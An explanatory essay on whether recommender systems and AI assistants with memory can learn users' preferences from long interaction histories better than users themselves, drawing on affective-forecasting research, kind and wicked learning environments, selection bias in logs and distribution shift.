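# Can models learn a user's preferences from long interaction histories when users themselves cannot?

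## What it means to learn a preference

Preference learning is working out what someone favours from evidence about that person. People learn their own preferences whenever they try something, notice how it went and expect more or less of it the next time. Streaming services, shops and chat assistants learn them by recording what each user did and using those records to guess what that user will want. This is called personalization. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2015 estimate that Netflix's recommendations influence about 80% of the hours its customers stream. Psychologists have long doubted that people are good at learning their own tastes, yet companies advertise software that learns them, so it is fair to ask whether software can learn a taste that its owner has failed to learn.

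Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket about once a month. Each time, she expects the show to be about a nine out of ten. On the way home, she would rate most of the shows a five or a six, because the view was poor, the set ran long, or she was tired by eleven. She still expects a nine when she buys the next ticket. After three years, her ticketing app has a record of all thirty-six purchases.

She seems to have learned very little, since her thirty-seventh forecast is as high as her first. The app has learned that she buys concert tickets, and it can predict with some confidence that she will buy the next one. It does well if judged by whether its predictions come true, but its record would be exactly the same if she had loved all thirty-six concerts.

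She may not be making a mistake. Perhaps she goes to see her friends and would keep buying even if she saw all her ratings together. We can't say that she or the app has her preference wrong until we specify which preference we mean.

### Four meanings of "preference"

Her *predicted preference* is whatever she expects to like most. It is based on self-forecasts, her predictions of how much she will like something or how she will feel, which psychologists call affective forecasts. People also use these forecasts to make larger decisions than which concert to attend, such as whom to marry or what career to pursue (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005, *Affective Forecasting*).

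A user's *chosen preference* is what she picks. Economists speak of revealed preferences, which *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines as the tastes that would make sense of a person's observed actions.

Her *experienced preference* is the option she enjoys most while it is happening, or just afterwards. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished what people enjoy from what they choose in terms of utility, the economist's word for how good an outcome is for someone. "Decision utility" is the weight an outcome carries in a decision, and "experienced utility" is how pleasant or unpleasant it is to live through. They argued that experienced utility can be measured and should not be assumed to match decision utility.

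A user's *considered preference* is what she would choose under better conditions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, list these conditions as adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Beshears and colleagues use a related term, "normative preferences", for a person's actual interests. The two can differ, because someone with good information and plenty of self-control might still choose against her interests.

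All four are comparisons, so the concert needs an alternative. Suppose it is a film at home, which she expects to be a six but usually turns out to be a seven. She predicts that the concert will be better and chooses it, but judged by experience, the film is better. Her considered preference is harder to determine because she has never made the choice with her own thirty-six ratings, a list of small seated venues she hasn't tried, and no countdown clock on the sales page. Under those conditions, she might settle on four concerts a year by bands she adores, or she might change nothing.

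In this example, her choices match her predictions, but neither matches her experience. If she buys tickets because she expects nines, then her purchase record mostly reflects her predictions, and a system that learns from it will also learn any errors in them.

Designers cannot get round this by asking in general terms for "what users really want". *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a fictional meeting at a technology company, where executives must agree on one number to optimise. One proposes engagement, corrected by occasionally asking people whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. Another wants to minimise regret on looking back. A third would use the engagement and regret of similar people with more experience of life. The engagement measure would probably keep the concert-goer's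 tickets coming, unless she answered no when asked. The regret measure might reduce them, and the effect of the third would depend on how older concert-goers had come to feel about their own concert-going. The dialogue also raises reasonable objections, that overriding a present desire for the sake of an inferred ideal one is disrespectful, and that regret is a poor guide when nobody knows how the alternative evening would have gone.

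### Two loops

A person who learns from experience predicts how much she will like an option, chooses, experiences the result, remembers it, and then updates her prediction for next time.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps in pain, but the next morning he has no memory of the shock and is indifferent between the toasters again. He predicts, chooses and experiences like anyone else, but he learns nothing. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people can learn from personal experience to maximise only the utility they remember. If someone remembers an evening as better or worse than it was, they base their next forecast on the memory.

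A textbook learning rule makes the steps more exact. Write *f* for her forecast, *r* for the concert as she remembers it, and *α* for the share of the gap that she corrects each time:

new *f* = old *f* + *α* (*r* − old *f*)

If she starts with a forecast of 9, remembers each concert accurately as 5.5, and corrects a fifth of the gap each time, she expects 8.3 after one concert and about 5.9 after ten. Even a fairly slow learner's forecast should therefore be close to accurate within a year, so if she still expects a 9 after thirty-six concerts, she is departing from the rule somewhere. She may remember the concerts as better than they were, she may barely update her forecast, or she may treat every band as a new case to which the earlier concerts do not apply, which is sometimes reasonable.

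The app runs a different loop. It stores what users did, infers from the record how likely each user is to respond to each item, ranks the items, shows the top of the list, and adds the response to the record. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides this cycle into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving results that affect what users do next. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) likewise describes a cycle in which the system determines what users see, users react, and their reactions become new training data.

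The two loops meet at her choice, which is the app's log entry, and again at the app's display, which supplies the options she predicts and chooses among. Most of her loop leaves little trace in an ordinary ticketing app:

| Her step | What happens | What the app can record |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | She expects a nine | Nothing, unless it asks her |
| Choose | She buys the ticket | The purchase, and what else was on the screen |
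| Experience | The evening is a five or a six | A ticket scan at the door, perhaps a rating the next day |
| Remember | A new tour date brings back the encore | Nothing, unless she writes about it |
| Update | She forms her next forecast | Only the next purchase, which mixes the forecast with price, company and free evenings |

The app gets good data on only one of the five steps. She and the app also check their predictions against different outcomes. She can compare how she expected an evening to go with how it went, if she remembers both. An app without ratings can only check whether she bought what it predicted, and in her case she does, month after month.

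### What recommender systems do with a log

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by predicted response. Lazar and colleagues explain that on a large platform it usually works in stages. A quick method first retrieves candidates from a huge catalogue. A slower model then scores each candidate, typically with a weighted sum of predicted clicks, likes and other responses, sometimes including predicted survey answers. A final pass adjusts the order, for instance to avoid showing ten near-identical items in a row.

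The predictions often come from collaborative filtering, which estimates a user's response to an item from the responses of users with similar histories. If people who liked the same twenty bands as the concert-goer also liked a twenty-first, the system recommends it to her without any information about how the band sounds. Some methods use such overlaps between items directly. Another method, matrix factorization, gives every user and item a short list of numbers, fitted so that multiplying a user's list by an item's reproduces the known responses and predicts the unknown ones.

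Chen and colleagues write a person's rating of a film as a sum of four parts, and the sum works equally well for concerts:

*rating* = *q* + *μ* + *τ* + *ε*

Here *q* is the item's general appeal, *μ* is how generously this person uses the scale, *τ* is the match between this person and this item, and *ε* is the effect of chance events on the occasion. Suppose a show's general appeal is 7.5, she rates shows two points lower than other people do, and fans with her history like this band half a point more than otherwise expected. The forecast is 6. If the sound desk then fails and she gives the show a 5, *ε* is −1, which neither she nor the model could have predicted.

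An app that collected her ratings would therefore estimate about six fairly soon, while she went on expecting nines. Even if her low *μ* just means that she marks strictly, she is still forecasting badly when she predicts nines on her own scale. An app that collects only purchases can do the same calculation with ticket purchases in place of ratings. It will get a good estimate of how readily she buys, but its designers couldn't tell from the mathematics that they had estimated the wrong quantity.

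### What the log holds and what it lacks

An interaction log is a record of what a user was shown, did, rated and said over time. Lazar and colleagues list the usual contents on a big platform as impressions (what appeared on the screen), clicks, likes and dwell time (how long someone lingered). Shops also log purchases, and film sites log ratings.

The log normally has no record of what the user expected. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) observe in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* that platforms collect ratings and viewing records as people use them, but have to ask for beliefs about things people have not yet tried. They collected such beliefs on MovieLens, a film-rating site that researchers have used for years. From March 2023 to May 2024, a row on the homepage offered each member eight films. A member who marked one as unseen could enter the rating they expected to give it, from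 half a star to five, and how sure they were, from one to five. The researchers also logged every prompt that members ignored. By Chen and colleagues' count, 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts went unanswered.

Expectations also help explain the gaps in a log. If the concert-goer has never bought an opera ticket, she may dislike opera or have no idea whether she would like it. Her purchase record is the same in both cases, but Aridor and colleagues note that data on beliefs can be used to distinguish them.

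Experiences away from the screen can also affect what a person will like. Chen and colleagues give the examples of someone who may love a director's early films but never have rated one, may have disliked a trailer, or may have heard a trusted friend talk about a film all week. Each of these could change a forecast without being recorded on any platform.

### Assistants that remember

Chat assistants built on language models now have "memory", which means that the system stores information from past conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which the system wrote mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and assembles notes without any request. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a stronger version in June 2026, describes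 memory as "what helps ChatGPT learn your preferences". Users can read a summary of what the system holds and correct it. Anthropic's Claude works similarly. Since August 2026, it has added topics to memory during a conversation instead of summarising afterwards as it did before, according to *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (McNeal, 2026).

Users explicitly request few of these notes. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and searched the messages behind them for words such as "remember" or "store". They found explicit requests for only 84 entries, about 4%. This search would miss requests worded differently, so the true share may be somewhat higher, though *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64%, in 7,051 memory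 updates.

The entries go well beyond what a shop would know. Dash and colleagues classified 52% as containing psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. They also judged that 84% were directly grounded in what the user had told the system, but an entry can match what a person said without matching what she enjoys. If the concert-goer tells her assistant that she loves live music, the note "loves live music" accurately records what she said, whether or not she enjoys concerts.

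Still, conversation can capture things that a purchase record cannot. If a user says on Friday that she expects a great night and complains on Sunday that it dragged, the log holds both a forecast and an experience of the same event. But it holds both only if she happens to mention them. The preferences that OpenAI lists are mostly simpler: instructions about how to respond, personal facts and constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit ones such as living near San Francisco. Its memory tests check whether the assistant recalls useful context, acts consistently with stated preferences and keeps its notes up to date. An assistant could pass all of them without any record of whether users enjoyed what they chose.

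### The two claims

Stated carefully, the claim that users cannot learn their own preferences means that people err in a consistent direction when they predict how much they will like something, and that experiencing the outcome does not correct these errors. Wilson and Gilbert state the first part firmly, writing that people "routinely mispredict" how much pleasure or displeasure future events will bring. How large the errors are and whether repetition reduces them are separate questions.

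The other claim is that a model with a long log can learn what the user cannot. To do this, the model would have to predict better than she does how much she will enjoy the evening, or what she would choose on reflection. Predicting her next purchase, as the ticketing app already does, would not be enough.

Chen and colleagues set out two bodies of theory that disagree about this. What they call the crowd view holds that statistics drawn from many people's behaviour beat individual judgment. On this view, the reactions of similar people are a better guide to how a user will find an evening than her own imagination, and the data already contain anything she could add. The opposing view goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances, scattered among individuals, which no central authority can collect in full.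 If that is also true of taste, the user knows things about herself and this particular concert that no log contains, however long.

Neither claim implies the other, since models might do worse than people who forecast badly, or improve on people who forecast quite well. The concert-goer and her app could also both be wrong if the evidence each receives differs systematically from her actual enjoyment. Psychologists call such a learning environment "wicked", and in one, another thirty-six concerts would not improve either's forecasts.

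## Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of a wicked learning environment in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, using a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. Early in the twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He thought the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting who would develop it. He was right every time, because his fingers carried the infection from one mouth to the next. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) quotes Thomas's conclusion that the physician was "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook who infected dozens of New Yorkers.

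The physician had plenty of experience and clear feedback, but his examinations caused the illnesses that he took as proof of his skill. Examining another hundred patients in the same way would only have made him more confident. To discover his mistake, he would have had to predict typhoid in some patients without touching their tongues.

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, Hogarth (2002) describes a kind environment as one in which people receive accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in judgments that are quite wrong. The distinction goes back to his 1978 work with Einhorn on how people's own actions distort the feedback they get. For example, if you smile at an acquaintance and she smiles back, you may conclude that she likes you, although she might not have smiled if you hadn't.

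### Two settings, six cases

The 2015 paper makes the definition more exact by separating the learning setting, where people gather evidence, from the target setting, where they use it to predict or choose. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically.

Hogarth and colleagues illustrate this with a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their later work, and who now uses the test to judge new applicants. They distinguish six cases:

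| Case | How the settings compare | What happens to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict job performance perfectly |
| B | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C | The learning setting covers only part of the target setting | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have performed |
| D | The target setting covers only part of the learning setting | The local university has lowered its standards and the best candidates no longer apply, but the manager doesn't realise |
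| E | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | The people he hires get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which raises their performance |
| F | They have nothing in common | He judges candidates by their appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

Cases A and B are kind, and the other four are wicked. The typhoid physician belongs in Case E because his actions changed his patients' outcomes, just as the mentors changed how the new employees performed.

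### A listener and a music app

Suppose a man listens to albums on a streaming app and rates each one out of ten. He and the app both have to predict how much he will like an album he hasn't heard. Hogarth and colleagues do not discuss music, so applying their cases to this example is an inference from their framework.

For Case A, his ratings would have to follow some rule without exception, such as an eight for every album with a saxophone on it and a four for everything else. Case B is more realistic. The app plays him random albums from its catalogue, and his rating depends partly on the music and partly on how he slept. Any single rating may be too high or too low, but the average gets closer to the true value as he rates more albums.

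Most people don't listen at random, though. In Case C, he plays a short preview of each album and continues only if he likes it. He might have come to like some of the albums he skips, but he never finds out, and the app gets no data on this either. One bad album may also make him avoid a band permanently, which psychologists call the hot stove effect.

Case D could arise if he changed jobs. He used to listen to loud, fast records on his drive to work, and he rated them highly. Now he works at home and listens only in the evening, while his children are asleep. The log covers both periods, so the app keeps suggesting music for driving. He knows he no longer drives to work and can discount those ratings, so the same history is wicked for the app but fairly kind for him.

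In Case E, the app saves the albums with the highest predicted ratings for Friday night, when he is relaxed and has the good speakers on. It plays the doubtful ones on Tuesday morning while he cleans the kitchen. The Friday albums get better ratings partly because he hears them in better conditions, so the app's predictions seem to come true. He can bias his own ratings in much the same way by listening closely only to the albums he expects to love. A system might also change his tastes, not only the circumstances in which he listens.

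The app is in Case F if his account contains only his young daughter's bedtime songs, and so is he if he chooses albums by the colour of the cover, assuming the colour is unrelated to how much he likes the music.

The same log can be a kind learning environment for one prediction and a wicked one for another. In Case C, the ratings are a fair guide to the next album he picks for himself after a preview, but a poor guide to an album the app starts playing without asking him.

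### Why a longer log does not remove the error

Case C is easy to put into numbers. Suppose his liking over all the albums in the catalogue would average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, so that he would give about two-thirds of them between 3 and 7. His impression of a preview correlates 0.6 with how much he would like the whole album, and he plays only the top quarter by preview. If both measures follow a bell curve, the previews in the top quarter average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Six-tenths of that advantage carries over to liking, so the albums in his log average

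5 + 0.6 × 1.27 × 2 ≈ 6.5

The albums he skips would average about 4.5. Now suppose that he or the app uses the log's average as the forecast for any album. The ratings in the log have a standard deviation of about 1.7, and dividing this by the square root of the number of albums gives the standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to push the average off:

| Albums played | Average in the log | Standard error | Error for an album drawn at random |
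|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 6.5 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | about 6.5 | 0.017 | 1.5 |

Playing 10,000 albums would take him twenty-seven years at one a day. By then the app's estimate of the average for albums he picks would be accurate to within a few hundredths of a point, but its forecast would still be 1.5 points too high for a random album and 2 points too high for one he would have skipped. He would do slightly better by playing two albums drawn at random and averaging those, with a typical error of about 1.4 points.

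He could also misjudge the previews from his log. He plays only albums with good previews, and among these the correlation between preview and liking is only about 0.35. He might reasonably conclude that previews are nearly useless, even though they help him avoid many albums he wouldn't enjoy.

Survey statisticians have the same problem with people who choose whether to answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an identity that splits the error of an average into three parts:

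*error* = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between an item's value and whether it is recorded, *N* is the population size, *n* is the number of items recorded, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the values in the population. For the albums, this gives 0.44 × 1.73 × 2, which is again about 1.5. The middle term depends only on the fraction of items recorded, so if he plays a quarter of the catalogue, it is 1.73 whether the catalogue holds 400 albums or 40,000.

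Bradley and colleagues found this kind of error in a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults who had received a first Covid-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figure. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

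A biased log might still give correct comparisons, for example by showing that he likes jazz more than metal even if both averages are too high. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes this case for large self-selected surveys. The Facebook survey gives mixed support, since its ranking of the states by vaccination had a rank correlation with the official ranking of only 0.31 in March 2021 but 0.78 in May.

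Real music data provide good evidence of Case C. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied Yahoo!'s LaunchCast radio service, where listeners could rate whatever was playing. In 2006, the researchers asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. Among 5,400 people with enough earlier ratings to compare, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs they had chosen to rate. When the same person had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the gap seems to come from which songs people rated rather than from harsher rating in the survey.

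The researchers then trained models on about 218,000 ordinary ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. A model that ignored the selection missed by 1.21 points on average, on a five-point scale. Making it more complex improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse. A model that accounted for the selection missed by 0.71 points.

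That model needed some random ratings, however. Marlin and colleagues worked out the pattern of selection from a few thousand ratings by 400 other listeners, who had also rated random songs. They found that a five-star song was about sixteen times as likely as a one-star song to have a rating on record. When they let the model revise this pattern to fit the 218,000 ordinary ratings, it still beat the model that ignored selection, but it did not come close to 0.71.

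The app in the album example could also get around this problem by recording what the listener thought of every preview. It could plot how much he liked the albums he heard against his impressions of their previews, then extend the line to the previews he disliked. If the relationship stayed linear, the app would correctly predict an average of 4.5 for the skipped albums. But these impressions are forecasts of how much he will like an album, and ordinary logs rarely include them.

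### Noise sets a ceiling

Random noise limits prediction accuracy in a different way. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate the same film trailers several times. Only 35% rated consistently, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. Even the best possible recommender, which would predict each person's average rating for each trailer, would be wrong whenever someone departed from that average.

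Researchers call this remaining error the "magic barrier", which *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm. They estimate it by averaging the variances of each person's repeated ratings of an item and taking the square root. The barrier makes good systems hard to tell apart. When Jasberg and Sizov compared three artificial recommenders over repeated rounds of ratings, the optimal one came first in some rounds and last in others.

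Noise limits correlations too. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) shows that a perfect predictor's correlation with the ratings is the square root of the share of their variance that isn't noise. If the music listener's settled liking varies across albums with a standard deviation of 2, and his mood adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest possible correlation is √(4/5), or about 0.89. Cumlin's estimates for real data imply limits of roughly 0.86 for films' average ratings on MovieLens and 0.71 for the average emotional intensity that people reported in 60 songs. These estimates count disagreement between people as noise, so they don't give the limit for one person.

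In Case B, more history brings the forecast closer to the listener's true average until it reaches the ceiling. Forecasts that are still wrong are too high about as often as too low. In Case C, forecasts are too high on average no matter how long he listens.

### Limits of the framework

A kind environment is necessary but not sufficient for accurate judgment. The concert-goer who expects every show to be a nine has presumably been to thirty-six concerts much like her thirty-seventh, so her environment looks fairly kind for that forecast, yet she still gets it wrong. Hogarth and colleagues say that errors in a kind environment must come from the person, who may be combining the information badly. Their framework covers only whether the information from past experience matches the situation being predicted, not how people combine that information or why they pay attention to irrelevant things.

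Kindness is also a matter of degree, and a noisy enough kind environment can allow worse predictions than a wicked one. The listener in Case C gets a forecast of 6.5 for a random album, which typically misses by about 2.5 points when both the bias and the spread of his liking are included. Suppose a second listener plays albums at random, but his liking has a standard deviation of 3 and nothing in his log explains the variation. His forecast is right on average but typically misses by 3 points.

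Changing environments are usually wicked, but Hogarth and colleagues say they can be kind if the learning setting reveals how they change, as with seasonal cycles. When a listener first switches to carols in December, the app may treat it as a change of taste. After three Decembers, it can learn the pattern, so a longer log helps. The app can't learn in the same way from the arrival of his first child, because that happens only once.

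People who know that their evidence is incomplete may still not know how to correct for it. Hogarth and colleagues write that it is unclear how to correct for the missing observations in Case C or the unrepresentative ones in Case D. They suggest that people often just assume that the settings match, partly because it is easy and partly because a rough answer is often good enough. The LaunchCast study shows that a correction is possible in Case C, but the researchers had to collect the missing kind of evidence.

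### When to trust intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a related conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, after several years of trying to find out where they disagreed. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often succeed. They agreed that skilled intuition requires stable relationships between recognisable cues and later events, and an adequate chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive. Stock pickers lack stable cues, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

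The stock picker fails because share prices are close to unpredictable, whereas the typhoid physician failed because he drew the wrong lesson from a completely regular pattern of illness in his patients. A predictable environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, good players improve their chances without winning every hand. A listener can likewise learn his tastes even if his ratings are noisy.

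People cannot reliably tell from their own confidence whether they are in a kind or a wicked learning environment. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

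Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with predictions made by formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to noisy environments, where a formula can detect weak cues and apply them consistently. This is a good reason to expect an app to beat its user in Case B. Consistency doesn't help in Case C, since the app would add the same 1.5 points to every forecast. An algorithm also needs a reliable measure of the outcome, which the ticketing app lacks.

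### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call the same mismatch "distribution shift", meaning that the data a model meets in use differ statistically from the data it learned from. Let *x* be an album's features and *y* the listener's rating. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the mix of *x* while the chance of each *y* given *x* stays the same, as when the app starts offering the listener more jazz and he likes jazz as much as ever. In concept shift, the mix of *x* stays the same but the chance of each *y* given *x* changes, as when the app offers the same albums but he can no longer stand the loud ones.

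Recommender systems are especially exposed to such shifts. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) explains that their logs contain only items that an earlier version of the system showed and that users then engaged with. According to *ELBO_TDS* (2025), these systems also implicitly assume that future interactions will resemble past ones, and companies often cope by retraining them every day or even every hour, which can make them unstable. Retraining helps the app catch up with a new taste, but the new data still leave out the albums that the listener always skips.

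The theory of distribution shift is more precise than the six cases about when a correction can work. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction in a new setting requires some assumption about how it differs from the old one. If the shift is purely covariate, a model can give more weight to past examples that resemble the new ones, but it must have some. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) therefore restricts its analysis to cases that are rare in the training data, excluding those that never occur there. If the listener has played three opera recordings in ten years, a model can give those three more weight. If he has always stopped at the preview, the model has no opera ratings of his to reweight and has to rely on other people's opinions of the operas they chose to play.

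## How accurately people predict what they will like

People can usually tell in advance whether an experience will be good or bad. Wilson and Gilbert argue that people routinely mispredict their feelings, but they accept that everyone knows a root beer will be nicer than a root canal. *Predicting Future Feelings* likewise states that the great majority of such predictions are reasonably accurate, since people know that losing a job or failing an exam will feel bad. Researchers disagree about finer predictions, such as how much someone will enjoy a concert or how long a disappointment will bother them. Their conclusions depend heavily on how they score the forecasts.

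### Absolute and relative accuracy

Absolute accuracy is how close a forecast's level is to the outcome. Relative accuracy is how well forecasts track which outcomes will be higher or lower. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast how much they will enjoy four evenings out, on a ten-point scale, and then go to all of them:

| Evening | Ana expects | Ana enjoys | Ben expects | Ben enjoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
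| Jazz club | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Comedy night | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Pub quiz | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Film | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Ana's forecasts are always two points too high, but they rank her evenings in the right order. Ben's forecasts and his actual ratings both average 5.5, and he is never off by more than a point, but he gives higher forecasts to the evenings he enjoys less.

If they could each go out only once, Ana should follow her forecasts, and Ben would do better to pick at random. When Ana compares two evenings out, her error is the same in both forecasts, so it cancels out. It doesn't cancel when she compares an evening out with something she judges correctly, such as a night on the sofa, which she rates 5.5. She would go out all four times, although she would enjoy only the jazz club and the comedy night more than the sofa. If a point of enjoyment is worth £10 to her, she would pay up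 to £35 for the jazz club, although it is worth only £15 more to her than staying in.

Choosing between options therefore depends on relative accuracy, while deciding how much to pay or give up for one also depends on absolute accuracy. The concert-goer who expects nines makes an absolute error by overestimating the concert by more than three points, and a relative error by ranking it above a film she would enjoy more.

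### Predicting a change in taste

The best-known evidence that people don't know what they will like comes from Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*. They asked people to predict how much they would like something in the future, then gave it to them every day for a week. The main study used plain yogurt, a pilot used ice cream, and both used short pieces of music. People most often predicted that they would come to like it less, even when they came to like it more or dislike it less. The size and direction of the changes varied a good deal from person to person, but the changes people predicted had little or no correlation with the changes they experienced.

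The psychologist Paul Rozin and Karlene Hanko got the same result with two new foods and two new body products. They had expected students' parents to predict better than the students did, but the parents were no better (Rozin, 2009, *Paul Rozin*).

These forecasters failed specifically at predicting whether they would come to like the yogurt more or less. Kahneman and Snell also found that tastes were substantially stable over the week, so someone who assumed that she would like the yogurt next Friday about as much as today would have made a reasonable forecast.

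Still, expecting to get bored can lead people to choose badly. O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, ran seven studies with 3,356 people. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once in full. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again and reported how much they enjoyed it. Those who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than the others predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. Two further studies suggested that this happens because people think they have seen everything and don't anticipate how much they will notice the second time.

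Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy* describes one of the studies, in which participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and 92% then chose a tour of a new city over watching the first one again. Most were willing to give up part of their pay to avoid the repeat, 12% on average. In O'Brien's last two studies, people gave something up to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new option.

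This is a more serious mistake than Ana's, because people paid for something that was no better than what they turned down. But O'Brien chose situations in which repetition was at least as enjoyable as novelty, so we can't tell from the studies how often people make this mistake in ordinary life.

### Why people expect too much

Wilson and Gilbert call the more general error the "impact bias", people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect their feelings. In one study they describe, college students predicted how happy they would be overall a year after a lottery assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference to their happiness, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy.

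One cause of the bias is focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much you will think about an event and underestimate the effect of everything else. A football fan who imagines his team winning doesn't also imagine a deadline at work or a car that needs fixing. Wilson and Gilbert report that fans make more moderate predictions after thinking carefully about what else will be going on. The concert-goer may make a similar mistake on a smaller scale if she imagines the band but not the bad view and the late train.

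Another cause is that people don't foresee how well they will cope, which Wilson and Gilbert call "immune neglect", by analogy with the immune system. People look for explanations of what happens to them, and they feel somewhat less strongly about an event once it makes sense to them. They also rationalise bad events, mostly without realising it. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if they had been rejected by a single interviewer rather than a team, presumably because one person is easier to dismiss. People did not predict this difference.

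Failing to consider how well one will cope explains errors about how people will feel after an event better than errors about how much they will enjoy it at the time. It could explain why someone expects to be miserable for months after losing a job, but it has less to do with mistakes about whether they will like an album while listening to it.

### Do forecasters and researchers mean the same thing?

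Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual procedure exaggerates the impact bias. Researchers ask someone to imagine an event and predict how happy she will be "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, they don't mention it and ask only how happy she is in general. Because the first question comes straight after a description of the event, she may think it means how happy she will be about the event, which is not what she later reports.

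Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and the other half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The wording made almost no difference. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters averaged 7.4 for the general question and 7.5 for the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.0 and 3.1.

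After Obama won, students' ratings of their general happiness were more moderate than the forecasts, as the impact bias would suggest. Students who rated their happiness about the result did not show this bias. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy as they had expected, and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of students who answered the general question said they took it to be about the election.

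The correlation between students' forecasts and their later feelings was 0.89 when they reported how they felt about the election result, and 0.30 when they reported how happy they were in general. The 0.89 overstates how well the students predicted their own feelings, because it combines Obama's and McCain's supporters, and predicting that Obama's supporters will be happier about his victory takes little self-knowledge.

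In an exam study, clarifying the question removed about two-thirds of the bias in students' forecasts of their general happiness. Students who got a lower grade than they expected had predicted a general happiness of 4.4 but later reported 6.4. Another group, who first answered two extra questions that clarified the meaning of "in general", predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0. Forecasts of happiness about the grade itself averaged 4.3, and later reports averaged 4.0. Individuals were less accurate than these averages suggest, since the correlation between predicted and reported feelings about the grade was only 0.31 across all students. Levine and colleagues point out that a "lower grade" could mean anything from a slight disappointment to failing the exam.

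A meta-analysis combined 84 studies in which people predicted their feelings, with 9,870 participants in total. When researchers asked people after a delay how they felt in general, people had overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. When researchers asked how people felt about the event itself, the overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and about zero immediately after the event.

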